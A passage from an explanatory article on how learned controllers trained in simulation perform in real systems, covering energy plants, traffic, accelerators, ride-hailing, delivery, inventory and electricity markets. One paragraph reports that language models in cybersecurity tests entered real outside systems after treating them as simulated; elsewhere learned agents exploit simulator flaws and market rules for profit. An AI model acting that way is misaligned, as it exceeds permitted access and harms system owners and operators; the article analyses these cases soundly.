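| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| CO₂, grams per kWh | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

In simulation the learned policy cut costs by 18 per cent and kept the heat supply closer to its target. In the real factory it cost 4 per cent more than the rules, and the temperature shortfall was three times as large. The operator's bill barely changed, and most of the loss fell on the production processes and the building, which received colder water.

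The real runs lasted three days, compared with 90 in simulation, and began at different temperatures. The small difference in cost could easily be chance. The temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss because the rules had the same shortfall in both settings.

Lademann and colleagues do not isolate a cause, but even after the engineers had fitted the simulator to real measurements, its two-day totals were wrong by 6 per cent for electricity and 5 per cent for gas. Several fitted values also ended at the edge of their permitted range, which often means that the fitting has compensated for something missing from the model or for a bad measurement.

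Some of the policy's weaknesses were already present in simulation. It switched the heat store constantly between charging and discharging, left one of the heat-and-power units off, and made no use of changing electricity prices. The researchers partly blamed the lack of forecasts among its inputs, which even a perfect simulator would not have fixed.

### A video game through a camera

Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, built a cheap physical test for controllers of connected devices. An agent on one computer watches a second computer's screen through a camera and plays the Atari game Breakout through an emulated keyboard. The parts cost less than 400 dollars, not counting the computers. The researchers put scores on a human scale:

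$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random play}}{\text{average human} - \text{random play}}$$

Random play therefore scores 0 and an average human scores 1.

| Where the agent trained | Where it played | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Simulator | 11.6 |
| Simulator | Camera image, game waits for each move | 0.01 |
| Simulator | Camera and keyboard, game runs continuously | 0.02 |
| Camera image, game waits | Same set-up | 0.65 |
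| Camera and keyboard, game runs | Same set-up | 0.49 |

The camera made the picture slightly blurred, dim and distorted, which would hardly bother a person. These changes reduced an agent that had played at more than eleven times the human level to almost random play, even though the game still waited for each move, so delay cannot explain the drop. Delay may explain part of the difference between 0.65 and 0.49, because the second agent had to play in real time with key presses that lasted 116 milliseconds.

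Training on the physical set-up helped, but the agents still could not handle a small change in the image. When the researchers moved the cropped camera image by five pixels, both physically trained agents fell to 0.02. Hodson's point that Breakout programs fail when the paddle moves slightly still applied in 2026 to the basic algorithm in this test, which dates from the mid-2010s. Physical training was also slow. Ten million steps took 19 days on the full physical set-up, compared with about seven hours in the simulator. Zhou and colleagues did not try to harden the simulator-trained agent against changes in the image, so the near-total collapse shows only how an unprotected policy performs.

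### Battery losses and biased sensors

Many smart-grid simulators ignore the energy that a battery loses. Suppose that a battery returns a share $\eta$ of the energy put into it. Buying electricity at a low price and selling it later at a high one pays only if

$$\eta \, p_{\text{high}} > p_{\text{low}}$$

In a simulator without losses, $\eta$, the fraction of purchased energy that can be sold back, is 1, and any rise in price allows a profit. With $\eta$ at 0.8, the selling price has to be at least 25 per cent above the purchase price to avoid a loss. A policy that buys at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and sells at 12 makes 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in the simulator. In the real system, it gets back 0.8 kilowatt-hours for each one it buys, sells them for 9.6 cents and loses 0.4 cents.

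*Towards Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with high Post-Deployment Performance* (Cubides-Herrera, Amaya and Duchon, 2025) addresses both this error and noisy or consistently wrong readings from charge sensors, in a microgrid with solar panels, a battery and one electrical load. During training, one program learned to tell simulated behaviour from real behaviour, and the policy lost reward for actions that led to situations unlikely in the real system. A second program, trained on records of normal operation, cleaned the sensor readings before the policy used them. In the best cases, the method cut energy costs by 2.6 per cent at a battery efficiency of 80 per cent, 17.5 per cent at 65, and 10.2 per cent at 50. The benefit may have been smaller at 50 per cent than at 65 because such an inefficient battery can save little even under perfect control.

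### Five sources of error

A simulator can get the physics wrong by leaving out effects as well as by using wrong numbers. The controller in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) learned entirely in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of one building, and then ran the heating in a real home without further training. The transfer succeeded, but the study lists heat from sunshine as one of the main mismatches, because it is difficult to model how all of it enters and warms a building.

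Leaving delays and faults out of a simulator can do more damage. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained traffic-light policies in one simulator and moved them to another, adding one kind of error at a time. The errors were noisy or broken sensors, delayed signals, different driving conditions and a changed objective, tested on road networks from five places in the United States, Germany and China. Every kind of error made the policies perform worse, and delay was the most harmful. The policies made a decision every 10 seconds, but the lights took 20 to 60 seconds to respond, so a command often arrived after the queue it was meant for had changed. Using a second simulator in place of the real system allowed the researchers to separate the causes, but the losses may differ in size on actual streets.

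An accurate simulator can become inaccurate as the real system drifts. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026) describes trained agents that could set up an electron beam in a handful of steps at AWAKE, an experiment at the physics laboratory CERN. Weeks or months after training, the agents needed more steps or failed altogether because the relation between the settings and the beam had changed, so a successful test on the first day would not have shown whether they would keep working.

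People may change their behaviour in response to the policy. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) took its traffic volumes from real counts at a junction in Kuwait but modelled all vehicles as the same kind of passenger car and all drivers as identical. Past counts also can't show how many drivers would switch to a route once its queues got shorter. None of the paired comparisons here isolates the error caused by such changes in behaviour. The closest measurement is the Overcooked experiment, in which self-play policies did much worse with people than with copies of themselves.

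Finally, a policy may learn to exploit the simulator's flaws. The controller in the 2026 grid contest that kept lines disconnected to cancel attacks shows how this can work, although its designers found that trick themselves. A learner can also benefit from flaws that nobody has noticed, simply because training selects whatever scores best. Suppose that 100 policies would each save 10 per cent in a real plant, and that the simulator misjudges each one by a random error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The best-looking policy will appear to save about

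$$10 + 2.5 \times 3 = 17.5 \text{ per cent}$$

because the largest of 100 such errors is typically about 2.5 standard deviations. The simulator is right on average, yet the chosen policy still disappoints by 7.5 points. Training compares far more than 100 possibilities, and a longer search may find larger errors. This could be why He and colleagues' direct policy came first in the fast traffic simulator and then fell behind the coordinating policies in the realistic one, but they did not trace the loss to a particular flaw.

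### What the three main remedies can fix

Domain randomisation changes the simulator's settings from one training episode to the next. If $\xi$ stands for the settings and $p$ for the range and frequency with which they vary, training looks for

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J(\pi, \xi)\right]$$

Domain randomisation resembles the robust planning in the theory section, except that the policy maximises its average result over the possible worlds instead of its worst result. System identification uses measurements from the real plant to set the simulator's values. Fine-tuning continues the policy's training on data from the real plant.

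Suppose the battery's designers know only that its efficiency $\eta$ lies between 0.5 and 1, and vary it evenly over that range in the simulator. A policy that cannot observe $\eta$ does best by acting as if it were 0.75, so it trades when the later price is at least 33 per cent higher. If the real efficiency is 0.9, the policy passes up profitable trades on price rises between 11 and 33 per cent. If it is 0.65, the policy loses money on every trade where the rise is between 33 and 54 per cent. With system identification, an engineer charges and discharges the battery, measures an efficiency of 0.8 and enters it in the simulator, so the policy learns the correct threshold of 25 per cent. But if the battery later ages to 0.7, the right threshold becomes 43 per cent and someone has to measure again. Fine-tuning could find the new threshold from actual profits and losses, but the policy would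 make some losing trades in the process.

| Source of error | Domain randomisation | System identification | Fine-tuning on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong physics | Helps if the true value lies in the range | Corrects wrong numbers, but not missing effects | Can correct both where the data show them |
| Delays and faults | Helps if designers include them | Can measure usual delays, but few rare faults | Learns usual delays, but meets few rare faults |
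| Drift | Covers changes within the range | Needs repeating | Needs repeating or continuous learning |
| People who react | Covers only the reactions that designers imagined | Old records don't show responses to a new policy | Can learn responses, but people may adapt again |
| Exploited flaws | Makes a flaw less reliable if it varies | Removes flaws that measurements reveal | Removes the reward for a flaw after it fails in practice |

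Fine-tuning on real data covers the most kinds of error, but it is the hardest method to permit on a power grid, where learning may involve a blackout. A policy can learn to handle a disaster this way only if the disaster happens.

Al Rafi and colleagues compared 18 remedies and found that the most effective generally estimated the missing quantity, such as the true number of cars behind a noisy sensor, rather than training the policy to tolerate any change. For delays, one method used a model to predict the state of the junction when the next command would take effect, taking into account the commands already on their way. Delay was the most harmful error but also the one from which policies recovered most. For the other errors, a method that helped on one road network could fail on another, and in some cases every method made the policy perform worse than it did with no remedy.

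### Particle accelerators, where transfer has worked

Some of the best evidence for successful transfer comes from particle accelerators. In *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing* (2023), Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues trained a policy to steer and focus the electron beam of ARES, an accelerator in Hamburg, by adjusting five magnets. Nobody could measure exactly how the magnets were misaligned or how the beam entered that section, so they drew both at random in every training episode, from ranges wider than they expected on the real machine. After six million training steps in simulation, the policy ran on the accelerator with no further training.

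Over 300 simulated trials, the median error in the beam's position and size was 4 micrometres. In 22 trials on the real machine, spread over nine days, it was about 24 micrometres. Part of the increase reflects the instrument, because the real screen can only measure to about 20 micrometres. The researchers thought the policy might also have fitted the simulator slightly too closely. The policy never left the beam worse than before, although in rare cases it made the magnet settings swing back and forth for reasons the researchers could not explain.

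The learned policy was compared with Bayesian optimisation, which builds its model of the machine from measurements taken during the task. The policy got closer to the target than Bayesian optimisation in 96 per cent of the simulated trials, but in only 13 of the 22 real ones. Bayesian optimisation performed about as well on the real machine as in simulation, because it had no training simulator to overfit. Earlier versions of the learned policy did excellently in simulation but sometimes did not work at all on the machine, so publishing only the final policy would make transfer look easier than it was.

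Other accelerators give similar results. Anzalone describes a policy trained only in simulation that corrected the beam's path at AWAKE in one or two steps, matching the performance of a policy trained on the machine. At COSY, a German storage ring, a policy trained with domain randomisation matched human operators' results in much less time. In the United States, researchers at the NSLS-II storage ring refitted their model to the machine's current state, and their controller kept the beam within about 1 micrometre of its path, compared with 5 micrometres for the standard method.

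Accelerators have advantages that grids and delivery fleets often lack. Physicists know the governing equations well, and the effect of each small adjustment is measured before the policy makes the next, so the policy can correct for small simulator errors. Magnets don't react strategically to the policy, and a badly focused beam at ARES mostly wastes researchers' time. A dispatcher who sends a van to the wrong district may not learn of the mistake for hours, while a customer waits at home.

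### Treating a real system as a simulation

An agent can also make the reverse error and treat a real system as a simulation. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published an assessment of four cybersecurity tests in which its models had entered real outside systems after being told that they were in a simulation. The company had first described this largely as a mistaken belief, but in the assessment it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the systems as simulated or as fair targets, despite considerable evidence to the contrary.

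## Learned controllers in real operation: power, cooling, transport and inventory

Companies have used learned policies to run cooling plants, match passengers with drivers and order warehouse stock. These policies learned from company records, in simulators or on the live system. The companies' published methods involve no self-play or training opponent, so they took only the algorithm and the practice of scoring a task from games. Most of the companies also gave the policy a narrow job and left the rest to older software.

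| System | What the policy sets | Limits and human control |
|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres, 2018 | Cooling equipment | Two safety checks; staff can return to ordinary rules at any time |
| Two commercial sites, 2021 | Water temperatures and which cooling machines run | The building's control system can change an unsafe command |
| Lyft, 2021 | The value of each possible match | A separate optimiser makes the matches |
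| Alibaba's Tmall, 2025 | Orders for each product and warehouse | Staff set the targets for stock and shortages |
| DoorDash, 2026 | One weight in the dispatch program, within 20 per cent of its usual value | The dispatch program rules out infeasible assignments |
| DiDi in Brazil, 2026 | How long to hold back a possible match | A maximum holding time, alarms and a way back to an earlier version |

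### Cooling: from advice to direct control

Google's first AI program for data centre cooling, in 2016, only made recommendations. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced its successor, which controls the equipment directly. According to 9to5Google, a technology news site, the program discards actions in which it has low confidence. The rest must pass two checks against safety limits, first in the cloud and then in the data centre's own control system. If staff switch off AI control, the site returns to its ordinary rules.

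DataCenterNews Asia's *Google reveals AI system taking charge its data centres* adds that Google kept the program's operating range narrow at first. After some months the average energy saving was about 30 per cent. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to savings elsewhere, since a site that ran inefficiently before has more to gain.

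The later trials in commercial buildings are better documented. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of an algorithm similar to Google's on a university campus and on a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The researchers had no accurate simulator, so they retrained the program every day on the sites' records and on data from the days when it controlled the cooling.

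Every five minutes the program samples about 100,000 combinations of settings. For each combination $a$, several neural networks predict the energy use and the readings that have limits, such as temperatures. The networks started from different random values, so the spread of their predictions is a rough measure of how little the data show about that combination. With $\mu$ for the average prediction, $\sigma$ for the spread and $u$ for a limit, the program normally picks

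$$\min_a \; \mu_E(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_E(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu_c(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(a) \le u$$

where $E$ stands for energy and $c$ for a limited reading. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, one combination has a predicted use of 300 kilowatts with a spread of 10, and another has 290 with a spread of 30. The program takes the first, at 310 against 320. This is a form of planning for bad cases, but the spread usually shrinks as data come in, so the caution fades where experience has made it unnecessary. On some randomly chosen steps the program does the opposite and favours settings it is unsure about, in order to learn, while still respecting the predicted limits.

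The learned program and control rules from Trane, a maker of building equipment, ran each site on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The program used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, although engineers had tuned Trane's rules beforehand. It kept within the comfort and safety limits about as often as the rules did, so the saving does not seem to have left the occupants worse off. The gain was smaller in hot weather with heavy demand, when the machines run near full capacity and there is little to optimise.

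Two of the difficulties would arise in almost any system that learns from old records. The previous rules had nearly always chosen the same settings, so a network could predict past energy use well from the weather and the building's demand while ignoring the settings, which would make it useless for control. The engineers caught the fault by checking what each network predicted if, for example, the chilled water were half a degree warmer, and comparing the prediction with what they knew of the equipment.

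The other difficulty was writing down what the building's managers wanted. The final list had 59 limits on actions and 24 on readings. The limits on actions sometimes ruled out every action, and some limits on readings were so tight that both controllers broke them. The managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but nobody had ever asked them to list them all in advance.

Learning from records can also make the learner's value estimates grow without limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a six-state example in which this happens even though every reward is zero. The failure requires three conditions: the training targets include the learner's own estimate of the next state's value, as in the Q-learning target described in the theory section; the values share parameters across states; and the data were gathered in different proportions from those the policy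 would produce. More data does not fix the problem. Luo and colleagues removed the first condition by training on the energy that the plant actually used over the following period.

Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports lower energy and water use across a range of weather conditions.

### A scheduling rule that people can read

Google also has to assign each job in its data centres to a machine, which it does with a program called Borg. Capacity is wasted when a machine runs out of memory while its processors are still half idle. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a better rule for choosing the machine, which a language model helped to find. The model writes candidate programs, automatic tests score them, and the best ones become starting points for the next round. A simulator built from records of past jobs scored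 the candidate scheduling rules. The search resembles Eurisko's and also produces a design that people can inspect.

Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The rule scores the machine as

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and Borg favours the highest score. The two fractions add up to least when $c$ and $m$ are equal. A machine where the job would take half of each scores −3. A machine where it would take a tenth of the processors and half of the memory scores −5.8, even though it has far more processor capacity to spare, because the job would leave most of that capacity with little memory to work with.

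By May 2025 the rule had been in use for more than a year and was recovering an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. Google chose it over a deep reinforcement learning policy. The rule performed better, and Google DeepMind says readable code is also easy to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. An engineer who sees a strange placement can work out the score by hand. Anyone who reads the code can see that the score doesn't depend on whose job it is, whereas engineers would have to test a neural network for that. A bad score can do only limited damage because Borg applies the rule only to machines that can run the job.

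### Ride-hailing: who waits and who earns

Dispatch involves small sacrifices even without a learned policy. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023), which describes the system at the American company Lyft, gives an example. Driver A is three minutes from a passenger and driver B is two minutes away. A minute later, a second passenger appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. Sending B to the first passenger and A to the second takes 12 minutes of driving in total, while the opposite assignment takes 8. Under the opposite assignment, the first passenger's driver takes one minute longer to arrive, but the second passenger's arrives five minutes sooner. Holding the first request until the second one appears adds another minute to the first passenger's wait.

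Lyft's policy learns $V(s)$, the amount a free driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours. Leaving out the discount factor, the value of a trip from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$r + (1-p)\left(V(s') - V(s)\right)$$

where $r$ is the expected fare and $p$ the chance of a cancellation. An optimiser then picks the set of matches with the highest total value every few seconds. The estimates of $V$ change continuously with live trips, so the policy learns on the real city.

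Suppose a driver's current position is worth 200 dollars and one trip in ten falls through. A 20-dollar trip to a quiet suburb, where $V$ is 185, is worth $20 - 0.9 \times 15 = 6.5$. A 12-dollar trip to a busy district, where $V$ is 210, is worth $12 + 0.9 \times 10 = 21$. The passenger going to the busy district gets priority despite paying less, because the driver will find more work there.

Lyft tested the policy in 2021 by switching it on and off for about a month in every region it served. The share of requests for which Lyft could not find a driver fell by 13 per cent, passenger cancellations fell by 3 per cent, and five-star ratings rose by 1 per cent. The company estimated the extra revenue at more than 30 million dollars a year and adopted the policy everywhere. An early version had not accounted for some complexities of the marketplace and recommended a noticeable number of poor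 matches.

Azagirre and colleagues conclude that drivers, passengers and Lyft all gained. The evidence that passengers gained on average is good, but the published results do not separate out passengers heading for quiet areas, who are the most likely to lose under this formula. The evidence for drivers is weaker because the table of results does not report their income, even though driver earnings are the policy's reward.

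DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, measured driver income. *ALIGN-HOLD* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that decides how long to delay a possible match in case a better one appears. Designers had set the reward weights for the previous policy by hand. For the new policy, a model first learned from DiDi's records to score matches, treating a completed trip as better than a related request that ended in a refusal or cancellation. The policy then trained in a simulator to raise that score.

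The trial ran for 28 days in May and June 2026 in five Brazilian cities, with about 100,000 requests a day. It alternated between the old and new policies every half hour. Completed trips rose by 0.57 per cent and driver income by 0.64 per cent, while passenger cancellations fell by about 2 per cent. DiDi has since extended the new policy to its whole Brazilian marketplace.

The researchers also tried versions with one part of the training method removed, and two of these had a different effect on drivers.

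| Version of the policy | Completed trips | Driver income |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | +0.57% | +0.64% |
| Without extra training on hard comparisons | +0.10% | −0.26% |
| Without the filter for ambiguous records | +0.17% | −0.37% |

Both reduced versions did slightly better on the outcome the reward was based on, but drivers earned less. A driver who would have earned 1,000 reais would have earned 2.60 to 3.70 reais less. A sacrificial tactic in a dispatch system would look like this. No single decision appears to harm drivers, and the loss is visible only because someone measured their income separately.

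The two losses in drivers' income may also be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues give no significance test for these versions. The main trial's result for income implies a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points. If the other tests were equally precise, the two losses would be about 1 and 1.5 standard errors from zero. The figures are a good reason to track workers' income in every trial, but they don't establish that either version harmed drivers.

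The full policy also changed which matches DiDi held back. It held back more matches with long pickups, long waits or drivers who seldom accept, and fewer of the others, so the total hardly changed. A passenger far from any driver is thus more likely to have a match held back. That passenger may then get a nearer driver or just wait longer. The average time to acceptance barely changed, and it can't show which outcome is more common.

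### Food delivery: combining orders

A courier who carries two orders at once saves time, but one of the customers may get a colder meal. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes how the American company DoorDash lets a learned policy adjust this trade-off. The existing dispatch program still assigns every order, running about every 20 seconds. On each run, the policy multiplies the weight on fast delivery at each store by 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2. A lower weight favours combined orders, and a multiplier of 1 restores the old behaviour exactly.

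The reward is the negative of the average, over all deliveries in the region, of

$$\alpha \, T_{\text{delivery}} + \beta \, T_{\text{excess}}$$

where $T_{\text{delivery}}$ is the time from order to doorstep, and $T_{\text{excess}}$ is the courier's time beyond what a direct trip would have taken. Averaging over the region matters because nearby stores draw on the same couriers. A policy rewarded for one store's deliveries alone could gain by pulling couriers away from its neighbours, much as the agents in Gathering gained by removing their rivals.

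DoorDash collected the training data cautiously on its live service. For two days, in half a per cent of its regions at a time, the program chose multipliers at random, and for two more days it mixed random choices with those of a first learned policy. DoorDash trained the final policy on these records. It still used the kind of target that can make estimates grow without limit, but guarded against this by calculating targets with a slower-moving copy of the network and penalizing high values for actions that were rare in the data.

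In the two-week trial, about 4,000 regions switched at random between the old weight and the policy every two hours.

| Measure | Old weight | Estimated effect of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Orders carried together | 47.52% | +0.495 percentage points |
| Courier's active time per order | 1,163 seconds | −1.3 seconds |
| Courier's wait at the restaurant | 277 seconds | −0.9 seconds |
| Time from order to delivery | 1,956 seconds | +1.0 second, may be chance |
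| Orders more than 20 minutes late | 2.09% | −0.012 points, may be chance |

The effects are tiny, and DoorDash could detect them only because it handles so many orders. The uncertainty range for the change in delivery time runs from about 0.7 seconds faster to 2.7 seconds slower, so the average customer lost almost no time. At dinner, the share of very late orders fell slightly. These measures don't include couriers' pay, and couriers paid by the order may view combined orders differently from those paid by the hour. Wu and colleagues recommend monitoring couriers' workload and differences between regions, and agreeing in advance on when to switch the policy off.

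An average over 4,000 regions can hide a problem that customers in a few of them would notice. If the share of very late orders doubled in 20 regions of typical size, the overall share would rise by only about 0.01 percentage points, which is as small as the effect that couldn't be distinguished from zero in the trial.

### Inventory: less stock without more shortages

Retailers need to order enough stock to meet demand without tying up money in excess inventory. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that by October 2025 ordered all the stock that the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba manages on its Tmall site, across more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. The policy trains in a simulator that replays the last 90 days of demand, and Alibaba aims to retrain it about every six weeks.

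Standard algorithms had worked unreliably for this task, so the developers built a traditional ordering rule into the policy:

$$\text{order} = \max(\text{target} - \text{stock}, 0)$$

A neural network sets a target stock level, and the policy orders enough to reach it, counting goods already on their way as stock. If the target is 500 units and the stock is 420, the policy orders 80. If the stock is 600, it orders nothing. This structure discourages obvious blunders, such as a large order for a full warehouse, but it is not a safety limit because the network could still learn to set an absurd target.

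The reward combines two measures chosen by managers: the share of days on which a product runs out, and the average time that goods spend in the warehouse. The first is a rough measure of harm to customers, because a day when one person finds an item unavailable counts the same as a day when a thousand do. Similarly, an outage of any size ended the game in the grid contests. Alibaba can't observe how many people wanted a missing item, so it estimates the number from the time of day when the stock ran out.

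Alibaba evaluated the learned policy in three ways, none of them a randomised trial. In July 2024 it tried the policy on a tenth of its imported products. Compared with the rest, their stock turned over 9.53 days faster and shortages fell by 0.83 per cent. But Alibaba had picked these products because their stock was badly managed, and some would probably have improved anyway. After a much wider launch in April 2025, the company simulated what the old methods would have ordered that month. Under the learned policy, imported goods stayed in stock one day less than in the simulation and domestic goods two days less, with no distinguishable change in shortages. In July and August, imported goods turned over 20 per cent faster than a year earlier, though changes unrelated to the policy could have contributed.

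Xie and colleagues put the reduction in stock at 350 million yuan, which saves Alibaba about 13 million yuan a year in financing. If shortages really did stay level, customers were no worse off, but the shortage figure is again an average across products with very different sales.

According to Alibaba's account, Amazon uses another method, which adjusts the policy by calculating directly how small changes in its orders would affect the total simulated loss. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports three randomised trials of such a policy at an unnamed "large e-retailer", covering thousands of products over several months. The retailer is probably Amazon, since Amazon staff use a method with nearly the same name in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025).

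| | Reward | Stock held | Quantity ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | No clear change | −15.2% | +31.1% |
| Trial 2 | +3.5% | +11.1% | −7.2% |
| Trial 3 | +2.7% | +3.3% | No clear change |

The first trial tested one version of the policy, and the other two tested a version trained with a different model of how ordered goods arrive. The first version bought almost a third more but had less on the shelves, with no reliable gain. The second version improved the reward, but by holding more stock. Neither the reward nor the stock level shows how many customers found an item unavailable. Maggiar and colleagues later built known features of good ordering rules into the network, as Alibaba did, and applied the method to standard inventory problems.

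### How much the lack of reported harm is worth

Nearly all of these results come from employees of the companies that run the systems, who have excellent data and a reason to publish successes. In its account, Lyft mentions its flawed early version in a single sentence and does not say whether it affected any passengers or drivers. The two DiDi results in which drivers earned less come from tests of whether each part of the training method was necessary, not from a search for harm.

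The people affected are also badly placed to report harm. A passenger who waits ten minutes too long cannot know that a policy held back a match, and a driver never sees the trips that went to others. Unlike an accident at a cooling plant, which would leave a damaged machine and a record, a policy that costs every driver a third of a per cent leaves nothing that anyone outside the company could find. A lack of public complaints would therefore be weak evidence that such a policy was harmless. Evidence of safety has to come from trials that measure each group's losses separately, and few trials so far have done this.

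### Why grid operators mostly keep to advice

Grid operators have been slower to hand control to AI, and mostly use it for forecasting, planning and advice. Britain's operator adopted it for solar forecasting, and RTE designed its contests with an assistant for control-room staff in mind.

Grid Mind, one of the best-known proposals for going further, also began as an adviser. Diao, Wang and colleagues developed it with funding from the State Grid Corporation of China and described it in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The program sets the voltage at each generator to keep voltages across the grid within 5 per cent of their nominal value, and it earns more reward for solving a problem in fewer steps. It trained using Q-learning with a neural network on a simulated 14-bus grid, in thousands of situations with random demand. Some situations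 also included a random line outage, the closest thing to an opponent in any of these systems. After training, it usually restored safe voltages in one or two steps.

In the proposed design, the program suggests an action with its expected result, and staff verify it before anything happens on the grid. The 2019 results come entirely from simulations, which leave out the seconds between one steady state and the next and keep demand within 20 per cent of its usual level. Grid Mind's reported use in a Chinese provincial control centre would be much stronger evidence, but only with figures on what the program could change by itself, how often staff rejected its suggestions and how the grid performed without it, and the 2019 paper predates any such record.

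The successful deployments help explain the operators' caution. Lyft and DoorDash could switch their policies on and off every few hours and count the results over a huge number of trips. A grid operator most needs to know about blackouts, which are too rare to count in this way. Suppose a region has a major blackout once in 20 years on average, and a learned policy would double the rate to once in 10. A year-long trial would pass without a blackout 95 per cent of the time under the old methods and 90 per cent under the policy, so the operator would learn almost nothing from a year without a blackout.

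Falling back on the old rules is also harder on a grid than in a building. A building warms slowly, so staff who switch off a cooling policy usually have time to correct any problems. A grid can collapse too quickly for a useful warning, as in RTE's 2021 contest, and an operator who takes over after a series of changes like the 2020 winner's has to run a grid in an unfamiliar state.

The companies' practice of giving a policy one small job may be easier to copy than their trials. For example, a grid operator could let a policy adjust, within a narrow range, how heavily a conventional program weighs redispatch cost against spare line capacity. The program would still enforce every limit. This would give up most of the flexibility that makes topology actions attractive, and a badly chosen weight could still leave the grid with too little in reserve.

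## Simulated markets: agents that profit from the operator's problems

When a grid operator lets a policy adjust a weight in its own software, the policy works for the operator. In an electricity market, the learning program may belong to a seller, whose income is part of the operator's bill. A bidder may reasonably treat the other sellers as opponents, because each megawatt-hour that one company sells is one that another does not. The market's operator and its customers are not meant to be opponents, since they need the electricity and do best when sellers compete to supply it cheaply.

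A reward equal to profit does not distinguish between a company that earns more by producing at lower cost than its rivals and one that earns more by making the operator need more help. The minimax guarantee does not extend to a market with so many parties. Simulated markets are a good place to look for the second, harmful kind of profit, because researchers know every seller's true costs and can rerun the same weeks without the learning agent.

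### Causing a problem and selling the remedy

In 2021 a German research team trained agents in a simulated market for reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Generators can supply reactive power to raise the voltage nearby or absorb it to lower the voltage. It is hard to transmit over long distances, so an operator with a voltage problem has to buy it locally.

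The simulated grid was a rural one with 97 buses. Its operator had to keep voltages within 5 per cent of the nominal value and line loads under a set limit, and could do so only by buying reactive power. The agent controlled nine loads at the end of one line, about 12 per cent of the grid's load capacity. The same owner had nine generators there, with 4 per cent of the generating capacity. Each quarter of an hour ran as follows:

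1. The agent set each load anywhere between zero and its maximum.
2. The operator's software calculated the cheapest purchase of reactive power that would keep the whole grid within its limits.
3. If no purchase could do that, the software loosened the limits step by step until it found a solution.
4. The operator paid the generators. The agent's reward was the profit of the owner's nine generators, minus a penalty for load settings that were physically impossible.

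The agent could only shift consumption by about an hour and a half, and the loads' average consumption stayed the same. It could not change the generators' prices or output.

The agents learned to switch the loads to full power together. Without extra reactive power, the voltage at the end of the line would have fallen below its limit, so the operator's software had to buy some. The surge also used up the capacity of the lines leading to the area, so distant generators could not help and the owner's generators were the only useful suppliers. Afterwards the agents cut consumption well below normal so that the loads had room to surge again.

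The payment rule made this very profitable. A generator that supplied $q$ megavars (the unit of reactive power) for an hour made a profit of

$$250\,q^2 \text{ euros}$$

so an increase from 0.2 to 0.4 megavars raised its profit from 10 euros to 40.

The team tested 15 separately trained agents on twelve weeks of data not used in training. All 15 earned far more than normal use of the loads would have, and the owner's profit rose by 323 per cent on average. Line overloads rose from 3 to about 2,216, and undervoltages rose from almost none to about 3,103.

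Several assumptions made this grid easy to exploit. The team tripled every load because the agent's nine loads might otherwise have been too small to cause trouble. A line counted as overloaded above 60 per cent of its capacity, so an "overload" here would not necessarily damage a real line. The agents also trained on a simulator of the grid they exploited, and an outside company would seldom have such a simulator. Agents trained with another learning algorithm never found the tactic and earned no more than normal. The size of the gain is therefore a poor guide to what agents could earn on other grids, but the results clearly show that the market's rules contained a flaw.

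The training included no opponent, and the reward did not refer to the operator. The operator's software had to stay within its limits at almost any price and did so predictably, so anyone who could threaten those limits could make money. The team suggested using a less heavily loaded grid and letting the software exceed its limits slightly when staying within them became too expensive.

### Inc-dec gaming

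A similar tactic can span two markets. Europe trades most of its electricity a day before delivery, in zones that each have one price and often cover a whole country. This day-ahead market ignores bottlenecks inside a zone, so the operator has to relieve them later through redispatch. In inc-dec ("increase-decrease") gaming, a company bids in the day-ahead market in a way that worsens a bottleneck and then profits from relieving it. Enron made the practice infamous in California in 2000 and 2001.

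Suppose the line from the north of a zone to the south is full and the day-ahead price is 50 euros per megawatt-hour. A northern plant spends 60 euros on fuel per megawatt-hour, so it should stay off. Its owner instead offers 100 megawatt-hours cheaply enough to displace a southern plant, and sells them for 5,000 euros. The line cannot carry this power, so the operator has to reduce northern output. Because electricity is abundant in the north, the owner can buy back the 100 megawatt-hours at 20 euros each. That costs 2,000 euros and leaves a profit of 3,000 euros on electricity the plant never generated.

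The south still needs the power. If southern plants charge 80 euros at short notice, the operator pays them 8,000 euros, and its net cost is

$$8{,}000 - 2{,}000 = 6{,}000 \text{ euros}$$

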